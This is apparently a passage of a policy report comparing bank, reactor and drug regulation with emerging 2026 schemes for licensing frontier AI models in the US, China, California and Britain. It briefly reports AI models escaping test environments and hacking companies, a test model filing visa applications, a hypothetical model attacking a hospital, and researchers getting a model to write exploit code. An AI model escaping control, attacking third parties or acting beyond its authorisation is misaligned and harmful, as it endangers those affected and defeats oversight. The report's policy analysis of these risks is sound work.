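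When examiners find a problem, they normally start by issuing a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if it is urgent. If the bank does not fix the problem, they can seek a private written agreement. The next steps are binding public orders, fines and the removal of executives. In the worst cases, the authorities close the bank.

### Why Silicon Valley Bank failed despite its supervisors

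Silicon Valley Bank held a California charter, and the Federal Reserve was its main federal supervisor. Most of its deposits came from technology companies and their investors and were too large for deposit insurance to cover in full. The bank invested much of this money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold securities and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected another $100 billion in withdrawals the day after. California closed the bank on 10 March.

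The supervisors had known about many of the bank's weaknesses. The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review lists 31 findings that were still open when the bank failed, 12 of which required immediate attention. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* notes that 31 was about three times the number at similar banks.

| Subject of the open findings | Number |
|---|---|
| Computer systems and data security | 13 |
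| Liquidity | 6 |
| Board, audit, suppliers and general risk management | 6 |
| Lending | 3 |
| Money laundering and sanctions | 2 |
| Interest-rate risk | 1 |

In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noticed weaknesses in how the bank handled interest-rate risk, but they did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. In late 2021 a new team considered lowering the bank's management rating. The previous team had called the bank satisfactory only months earlier, and the new team decided it lacked enough evidence for a downgrade so soon afterward. Officials lowered the rating in August 2022 and then began drafting a private agreement to make the bank fix its problems. They were still drafting it when the bank failed nearly seven months later.

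A shortage of supervisors contributed to the delay. The time they spent on the bank fell between 2017 and 2019, even as the bank grew rapidly. But by December 2022, 15 full-time staff were supervising this one bank, while CAISI's 2026 appropriation would pay for about 22 people to cover every frontier developer. The bank's supervisory team had access to its managers and internal reports, and that month the team told senior officials that liquidity was the bank's greatest weakness in a recession.

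The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* calls this approach "too deliberative". It partly blames a 2018 law that relaxed the rules for medium-sized banks, and a policy change that made supervisors gather more proof before acting. A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued instead that the supervisors had been quite assertive, but about paperwork and processes rather than the risks that sank the bank. The list of findings supports the witness's account of what supervisors focused on, but the unfinished agreement supports the Federal Reserve's criticism, because supervisors were also slow to act on the liquidity problems they had identified.

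There were other such cases. In 2011 the Federal Reserve's inspector general reviewed 35 failures of smaller banks and, according to the Federal Reserve, concluded that many examiners had identified the main risks but had not acted in time.

American regulators have since moved closer to the witness's view. In May 2026 the Federal Reserve expanded its new principles on when supervisors should issue findings and take enforcement action. To act against an unsafe practice, supervisors now need to show an "abnormally high probability of abnormal harm", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026). The Federal Reserve has also made it easier for large banks to count as well managed, and their ratings improved under the revised system (American Banker's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*).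 Concentrating on serious financial risks could keep supervisors from again issuing 13 findings about computers and one about interest rates, but the higher standard of proof could make them wait even longer to act.

The causes of the failure remain politically disputed. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes a new inquiry that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, had long sought. In a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators asked the inspector general whether that inquiry was a waste of public money.

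### Supervising an AI developer like a bank

Bank-style supervision would suit companies that update their models every few weeks. Officials who already knew Alder's staff and systems would not have to start over with each release, and they could monitor how the company used models it never sold. They could also copy horizontal examinations by running the same test on every developer's newest model in the same month.

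Confidential ratings are harder to recommend. Companies may be more candid with supervisors if their answers stay private, but secrecy kept Congress and the public from seeing how long Silicon Valley Bank's problems had gone unresolved. An AI authority could keep technical details confidential while publishing how many findings each developer had not resolved by the deadline.

Every insured American bank reports its assets, debts and capital each quarter in a standard format, and a 1991 law requires regulators to take stronger action as a bank's capital falls. Frontier AI has no equivalent accounts, and no comparable number summarises a developer's safety. Even bank figures can mislead. Silicon Valley Bank's capital rating was still satisfactory in August 2022, partly because accounting rules let it exclude large bond losses from its capital.

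Legislators could still borrow the idea of compulsory action. For example, if a developer left a serious finding unresolved for 60 days, the law could require the authority to restrict the model or publish its reasons for not doing so. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors faced no such deadline when they drafted their agreement. AI officials would need one even more, because governments can repay a failed bank's insured depositors but cannot recover a stolen model once copies have spread.

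| | Reactors | Drugs | Banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs a licence | Each plant and its operators | Each drug, for stated uses | The company |
| Who produces the evidence | The applicant, with NRC staff checking its calculations | The manufacturer, through trials whose data the FDA reanalyses | The bank, through standard accounts, and examiners through their own inspections |
| Who pays the regulator | Mostly the companies (84% of the NRC's 2026 budget) | Mostly the companies (78% of the review programme in 2024) | Mostly the banks, through fees and insurance premiums, though the Federal Reserve also has its own income |
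| What happens after approval | Resident inspectors and licence renewals | Safety reports, further studies, warnings and occasional withdrawal | Continuous supervision, confidential ratings and increasingly strict orders |

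## Do any governments already license AI models?

Congress has passed no licensing statute for frontier AI models like those for reactors, drugs and banks, which set out who must apply and what an applicant must show. But in June 2026 American officials forced one company to withdraw its newest models and persuaded another to hold back its own. Chinese officials have examined chatbots before their public launch since 2023. Whether either arrangement is a licence in law or only in practice depends on what happens to a company that goes ahead without permission.

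### An order that ruled out licensing

The Trump administration withdrew a draft order on AI security on 21 May 2026. The website Tech Jack Solutions said the draft required a 90-day government review before release, but this is hard to reconcile with the draft that Politico published a day later. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) reports that Politico's draft was nearly identical to the order President Trump signed on 2 June. If officials ever planned a compulsory review, they had probably dropped it before the leak. They would also have had trouble defending one in court. Just Security points out that it would have needed authority from Congress, and the order cites no statute that might provide it.

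Executive Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register, describes a voluntary process. The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of cyber skills, which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model is one. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", whom the company and officials choose together. Because the partners' early access comes after the 30 days, the public may wait much longer than a month.

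The same section states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. A closing clause, routine in executive orders, states that the order gives nobody a right they can enforce against the government, so a company with a complaint about its review cannot rely on the order in court.

The order has gaps. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model, and that the review could miss dangers if a major developer declined to take part or 30 days proved too short. Also, only cyber skills trigger the review, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens would fall outside it.

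### Three models in four weeks

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of security partners. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had helped attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

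On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to two models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the likely legal basis. The Commerce Department had often used the act to send private licensing letters about chip sales to China, but never one as broad as this. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, writing that a licence was "no longer required" to export the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. So for 18 days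 the United States licensed two AI models in the strict legal sense, though under an export law.

The cause was a report from Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) replied that every other model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government has not published its own evidence. The company trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong.

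The Commerce Department first cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported, and then lifted the controls on both models. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for these two models and future ones. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company failed to keep its commitments. These terms resemble licence conditions, and they continue after the formal licence requirement has ended.

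Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked it to limit the model to partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model in advance. About 20 companies got the preview on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI complied, but objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) to such a process becoming "the long-term default". Sam Altman then negotiated with Lutnick and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and said that OpenAI had made many changes during the talks (Fortune). OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

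In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, as its first to reach a "critical" level of cyber skill, meaning that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI itself slowed the release to do more safety testing, then gave access to a limited set of organisations and, within days, to paying customers.

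| Model | Who held it back | Period | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Commerce Department, through an export licence requirement | 12 June to 1 July | A new filter and more refusals |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Commerce Department, through the same requirement | 12 to 26 June for the first American organisations | Access returned in stages |
| GPT-5.6 | White House offices, through a request | 26 June to 9 July | Approved customers went first |
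| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Until September | More safety tests and a staged release |

### The framework that few people have read

The order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, and they finished on time. On 4 August the White House presented it to large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but decided not to publish it. The order makes the cyber threshold secret but does not classify the framework itself. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)).

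Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applies to closed models that are "state of the art" and pose national security risks, but defines neither term. Several officials conduct the review, rather than a single agency. The model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and the developer's own staff have limited access. Nolan (2026) notes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the limit on staff access would affect internal deployment, which many proposals neglect. The effect would be brief because officials asked companies to submit models that were almost ready for release.

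The framework expressly exempts open-weight models from restrictions once a developer has released them. A developer that dislikes the review can lawfully avoid it by publishing the model's weights. As a result, the strictest rules apply to closed models, which are the easiest to control after release.

Because of the exemption, the framework also leaves out the leading Chinese models, most of which are open-weight. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy told Axios that voluntary review "was never going to be the right tool" for them, since it depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with Washington (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, thought the exemption might even help Chinese developers. Officials told the industry at the August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight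 models (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026).

The secrecy has caused the most complaints. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) reported in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* that they argued secrecy entrenches the largest developers, because officials had briefed those companies and largely left out smaller and open-source ones. A company that doesn't know what reviewers look for can't plan its safeguards and launch date accordingly, and may discover the requirements only when a finished model is already costing it money. Semafor made a similar point about companies having to decide whether to opt in before seeing the terms.

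The complaint is weaker when it concerns who bears the burden, because many less advanced companies will probably fall outside the framework, and exemption may help them catch up. Nolan reports a subtler worry among open-source developers, that customers may come to prefer closed models because the government appears to have approved them. Publishing the unclassified parts of the framework would address much of this with little risk to security. But the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what nobody outside the briefings could establish, including which models the framework covers.

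### Has the American review become a de facto licence?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress gives the fullest argument that the US government already licenses AI models in practice. Conner argues that no single step created a licence, but that the steps together have that effect. The government used export controls against Anthropic ten days after promising a voluntary system, and two weeks later OpenAI accepted a request to restrict its own model. In Conner's view, the export controls are an implicit threat to every later developer, so it makes little difference that the review itself has no penalties.

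*What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also calls the order an involuntary licensing scheme in practice and says "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the result could be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration, called the approvals "almost vibes-based" and blamed a failure to hire experts in advance (PYMNTS).

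There is also evidence against this view. The requirement that stopped Fable 5 came from export law, before the order's review existed. OpenAI accepted its restrictions as a short-term step while officials designed a proper process. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. No developer has tested the system by openly refusing a request.

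That last fact can support either side. If companies settle their differences with officials in private, outsiders never see a refusal and cannot tell a voluntary review from a de facto licence. The best evidence is therefore what companies did when they disagreed with officials. In June, OpenAI said publicly that it wanted an open launch, but still waited 13 days. The review did work as a licence for the two leading developers in the summer of 2026. The evidence since August is weaker, because OpenAI had its own reasons to delay Astra and the framework's secrecy makes it hard to tell what officials asked for.

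Without published rules, this is a poor kind of licence even for people who want licensing, including Anthropic. In its June statement, the company supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Several bills would put some form of review into law.

### The September accord and its deadlines

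The administration added another set of promises on 29 September, when it published a new executive order and an industry accord. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president presented them as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The six signatories of the accord are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

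A task force called the Super Intelligence Force oversees the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and one of its vice chairs is Scott Kupor, who also runs OPM. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. Another vice chair, Emil Michael, will build a system for companies to warn the government of hacks, jailbreaks and other problems.

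The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification or "a failure to take responsibility". But *Trump's AI task force starts work* (Stan, 2026) reports that the October meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, and that Trump has described the accord only as "morally binding".

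The accord contained four commitments but no dates. The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the task force, and the White House published them on 3 December. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own staff team to watch over the safety of its models |
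| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic in-house standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that the company is keeping its promises |

The accord does not amount to a licence, even a de facto one. A company could meet all these deadlines without showing that any particular model is safe. It must hire an auditor by the end of the year, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing, and no release depends on the result. The board committee need only "aim" to meet, and there is no penalty for missing a date. The accord could still matter if officials treated a broken promise as a reason to use other powers, as Lutnick threatened to do with the conditions he set for Anthropic.

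### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Anyone who offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, this covers almost any public chatbot. The rules do not cover a model that a company uses only internally or for research. They apply to services rather than models, so they do not clearly stop a developer from publishing weights.

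The applicant first files with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. The filing includes a report on the applicant's own security assessment, its terms of service, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Provincial officials check the filing and can test the model themselves. They then pass the case to the CAC in Beijing, which makes the final decision and publishes the names of approved services.

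A technical document from February 2024, which later became the basis of a national standard, describes the tests. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. The company must write at least 2,000 test questions and try at least 1,000 of them on the model. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

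Two further tests check when the model refuses to answer. It must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer. The second limit prevents a company from passing with a model that avoids every mention of politics or history.

These tests are easy to repeat, which helps officials handle many applications. But a model could pass all of them and still be very good at hacking into a bank. The 2024 document advised developers to watch for deception, self-replication and help with weapons, but it set no test for any of them. The American review, by contrast, concentrates on cyberattacks and does not examine ordinary content. Neither these tests nor the American review would show whether a model was likely to escape its developer's control.

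The CAC published its first approvals at the end of August 2023. Baidu had unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot that March and opened it to the public on 31 August. About 300 services had completed the process by the end of 2024, and more than 600 by November 2025. Simpler products that run on an already approved model can use a quicker local registration. The CAC does not publish refusals, so outsiders cannot calculate the pass rate.

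The 2023 measures also set no deadline for a decision. Older rules on algorithms give officials 30 working days once a file is complete, but the full process for a chatbot often takes months. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that its model had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear. The company asked its competitors what to change and passed the second time. This resembles the American critics' complaint about unknown requirements, even though China publishes its technical standard.

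Chinese law calls this procedure a filing rather than a licence, and the distinction has legal force. Under the Administrative Licensing Law, a ministry's own rules cannot create a licence, which requires a national law or a regulation from a higher authority. The 2023 measures are departmental rules, issued by the CAC and six other agencies. But officials judge each service before it opens, and a company that skips the process breaks the rules. The authorities can order it to suspend the service. The CAC said it dealt with more than 3,500 AI products in the first months of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, which also targeted services that had skipped the filing.

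The James Madison Institute, an American think tank that opposes pre-release vetting, says the Chinese government has a veto over which AI products its citizens can use. This is accurate for products offered openly to the public. The institute warns that the US government could gain a similar power, because an administration that controls access to the market can demand favours in return. The risk is greater when the requirements are secret.

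On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. A national law could make its filing requirement a licence in name as well as in practice. The standards might also cover training and internal use, which the present rules leave out. The government has not published a draft, so these are only guesses.

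### What could a refused developer do?

Under the definition used for reactors and drugs, China's filing requirement is legally a licence for public services, even though it is called a filing. The American export controls were also legally a licence for two models until 30 June. The American pre-release review is at most a licence in practice.

A Chinese developer whose model fails can correct it and apply again. It can also build its product on a model that has already passed, sell to businesses without offering a public service, or launch abroad. In principle it could ask for an administrative review or sue, but a lawsuit would be unwise because the CAC is also an office of the Communist Party and the company will need its approval again for the next product.

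An American developer that gets an unfavourable answer in the voluntary review formally has more freedom, because officials cannot refuse permission and it may release the model anyway. But this also means it has no decision to appeal against. If the Commerce Department then sent it a letter like the one Anthropic received, the company could apply for an export licence and normally appeal within the department. The 2018 act exempts most of these decisions from the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies in court, so the company would have to argue that the department had violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers. Such a case could take months, whereas Anthropic got its models back in less than three weeks by negotiating.

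## What would the laws now proposed create?

The American pre-release review gives developers no published criteria and no decision they can appeal. Three federal proposals would put a regulator with statutory powers in charge. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, have released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. The third proposal is a revised version of the FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

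### Three versions of a federal regulator

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each of the bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ on who does the testing and what happens before a release.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
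|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | One Democrat | Two Democrats and one Republican | One Democrat |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| Before release | The developer needs approval | The model must meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model |
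| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

Only MONITOR is plainly a licensing law, though the SAFE draft comes close, because government evaluators would test each model before the company deployed it. Whether a law requires a license matters most when the regulator is short of staff. Under MONITOR, a model that nobody has had time to review would stay off the market even if it were safe, while under FRONTIER a dangerous model could go on sale if officials failed to notice it.

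Those tests would also cover internal deployment, which a licence required only for release would not. The evaluators would work inside the companies, much as the NRC's resident inspectors do at reactors. MONITOR and FRONTIER rely instead on independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government approves to check developers.

The SAFE draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. In the Lyon example, the hospital could sue Alder even though none of Alder's employees meant the model to attack it.

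An earlier draft bill, the Great American AI Act, gives an idea of the likely cost. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published it in June. It would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to a summary from Trahan's office, and allowed CAISI to charge fees and pay more than the normal federal scale. At IFP's rates, $100 million a year would support 219 staff. Placing ten evaluators in each of ten companies, as the SAFE draft might require, would take up nearly half of them.

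The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft. *Congress moves at tech pace* recounts how Obernolte and Trahan turned the part on frontier oversight into a separate bill in seven weeks and introduced it on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties. The July version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as California's, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A company counted as a frontier developer as soon as it started training such a model, so its duties could begin before the model existed. The bill allowed fines of up to $10 million a day. At that rate, Alder, with $2 billion in revenue, would owe $60 million after six days, which is the most the EU could fine it.

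Trahan's revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not signed on to it, though the two are still talking. The June draft would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would sign on to a bill that overrode state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Claude Mythos's cyber abilities had motivated her to support the draft. The July version already overrode less, and Nat Purser of the auditing group AVERI praised its "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

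### Limits on how fast models improve

The SAFE draft is the first of these bills to address the pace of development. It would let CAISI require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that these powers would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The powers are aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

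A limit on inputs would be easier to enforce than one on capabilities. Suppose CAISI let Alder increase the computing power it uses for research by at most 50% every six months. Alder could go from 10,000 chips to 33,750 in 18 months, and officials could check this against its data centre records. But if, over the same period, better methods doubled what each chip could achieve, Alder's effective research capacity would grow almost sevenfold.

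A limit on capabilities would deal with that problem but would need a reliable way to measure them. A rule might, for example, let a new model handle tasks up to twice as long as the previous model could. METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos was too imprecise for officials to have used it to tell whether the next model complied. The draft's wording suggests that companies might propose their own limits and then have to keep to them, as they do with safety frameworks in California. CAISI would then need enough expertise to recognise a limit too loose to have any effect.

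Opponents can fairly object that these limits would bind American developers but not their foreign competitors. Supporters can answer that a company may be unable to slow down alone, even if its staff think it should, because its American rivals would overtake it. A rule binding all American developers would remove that pressure, but only an international agreement could remove the pressure from foreign competitors.

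### The 18-month wait

Under the SAFE draft, the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost as soon as the bill became law, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the draft's biggest problem, since several generations of models could appear in the meantime.

Some delay is unavoidable because CAISI would have to hire evaluators, get them security clearances and write standards that could survive a lawsuit. In the meantime, the secretary would have the power to halt a model but no evaluators in the companies to identify which models should be halted. Congress could reduce this problem by starting the simpler duties first. Companies can report incidents and give CAISI access to models before the safety standard is final.

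### California's proposals

California may act sooner. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations under which the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline safety standards. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the recommendations call for independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

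Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes two related bills that legislators introduced on 7 December, the first day of the new session. AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would have the state assign independent evaluators to large frontier developers. It would also let the Office of Emergency Services suspend a model's training, use or release. Under SB 53, that office now mostly receives reports, so it would need many more technical staff.

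The second bill, SB 27, would require developers to report every month how they divide their computing power between reducing risks, research and serving customers. Independent checkers would verify the figures. The Office of Emergency Services could limit the computing power used for frontier research, set a minimum share for reducing risks, and delay the internal use of models that automate AI research.

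A state law could be unusually effective because several leading developers are in San Francisco. A Californian order could stop Alder from running its model internally, which a European withdrawal order might not do. Alder could move its research to another state, but it would have to persuade its staff to follow. Companies might also argue that California was regulating the whole country's commerce, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a Californian ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all of those pigs.

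### Would an American licence survive in court?

Free speech is the more serious constitutional problem, because requiring a licence to release a model could amount to a prior restraint. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, sued for the right to publish his source code, and in 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges ruled that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. That ruling is not a binding precedent, because the full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules. Another appeal court held in 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code.

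Supporters of licensing can point to *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a 2001 case about a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. The judges agreed that code is speech but still barred a website from posting the program because of what it did when someone ran it. Model weights may get less protection than source code, because programmers read source code to learn from one another and nobody can read the billions of numbers that make up the weights that way.

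The outcome of a free-speech challenge would depend largely on what the licence tested. If officials refused approval because a model could break into computer networks, they could argue that they were regulating a function rather than speech. Courts would then probably ask whether the law served an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court applied a test of this kind in January 2025, when it upheld the law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. If officials refused approval because of a model's political answers, as Chinese officials can, they would almost certainly lose in court.

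The same distinction could decide who bears the burden of proof, which *Freedman v. Maryland* put on the film censor. But in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a case about rally permits, the court said *Freedman*'s full procedure is unnecessary when a permit does not depend on what people want to say. The law must still give officials clear standards and let applicants go to court. MONITOR would be legally safer with published criteria and a firm deadline, which developers also want.

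Companies would have their strongest free-speech case against a law that stopped them from publishing open weights, because other people study published models and build on them. Their case against limits on internal deployment would be weaker, because a company that uses a model to run experiments in its own data centre is not obviously speaking to anyone.

The other main challenge is that Congress cannot hand its power to make laws to an agency. Congress must give officials an "intelligible principle" to follow, but the Supreme Court has rarely enforced this strictly and has not struck down a federal statute for lacking one since 1935. It has accepted instructions as broad as licensing radio stations in the "public interest", and in 2025 it rejected a similar challenge to a telephone subsidy programme by six votes to three. A duty to block models that pose an unreasonable risk of mass casualties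 would be more specific than the instructions in either case.

The Supreme Court is stricter when an agency claims a sweeping new power under an old or vague law. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it required clear permission from Congress for agency decisions of great economic and political significance. That is a strong reason to pass a new statute instead of stretching the Defense Production Act to cover AI. It is also a reason to name unusual powers explicitly, as the SAFE draft does with limits on growth. The draft would be easier to defend in court if it also specified when CAISI should impose those limits, for example when a developer cannot show that its staff still understand and control the research.

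Private testers raise a narrower version of this problem. The Supreme Court ruled in 1936 that Congress could not let some coal companies set binding rules for others, but it has since allowed private bodies to help an agency that makes the final decision. The verification organisations under MONITOR and FRONTIER could therefore test models and recommend an outcome, while government officials decided whether to block a release. The court also ruled in 2024 that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury when the government seeks civil penalties, so an AI regulator would be prudent to seek large fines in an ordinary federal court.

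### Why Britain is waiting

The British Parliament faces no comparable obstacle, because judges can declare that an act violates the right to free expression but cannot strike it down. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham's government wants to settle international principles first.

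There is a reasonable case for that order. Most frontier developers are American, and a company that disliked British rules could withhold a model from British customers. Common principles would make this less tempting. But agreeing on them could take years, and principles alone would not give UK AISI a right to see any model. A short bill that made UK AISI's voluntary testing compulsory need not conflict with a later agreement.

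### The argument in Washington

In arguing for the SAFE draft, Maloy says companies should show "they've done their homework" before a powerful system goes into wide use. In her office's statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs pointed to models that had escaped their test environments and hacked other companies. Some developers now want legislation as well. Newsweek quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, as writing that governments will need to define the "safe frontier" for AI development in law in 2027.

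But companies do not all want the same law. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

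The older objections about cost, delay and Chinese competition apply to all three bills, and most strongly to MONITOR because every covered model would need approval. Industry also has reason to object to the treatment of state law, since developers could pass a federal review and still face a different test, or a shutdown order, in California. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry, civil society and labour groups opposed even the June draft, which would have overridden state laws. Supporters want to keep state laws partly in case a hostile administration weakens the federal regulator. One compromise would let states add requirements but have them accept the federal test results, so that developers did not repeat the same work.

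Other proposals overlap with these three. A bipartisan House bill introduced in July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). A Senate draft reported in September would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

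None of these proposals has come close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Unfinished bills will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to introduce them again.

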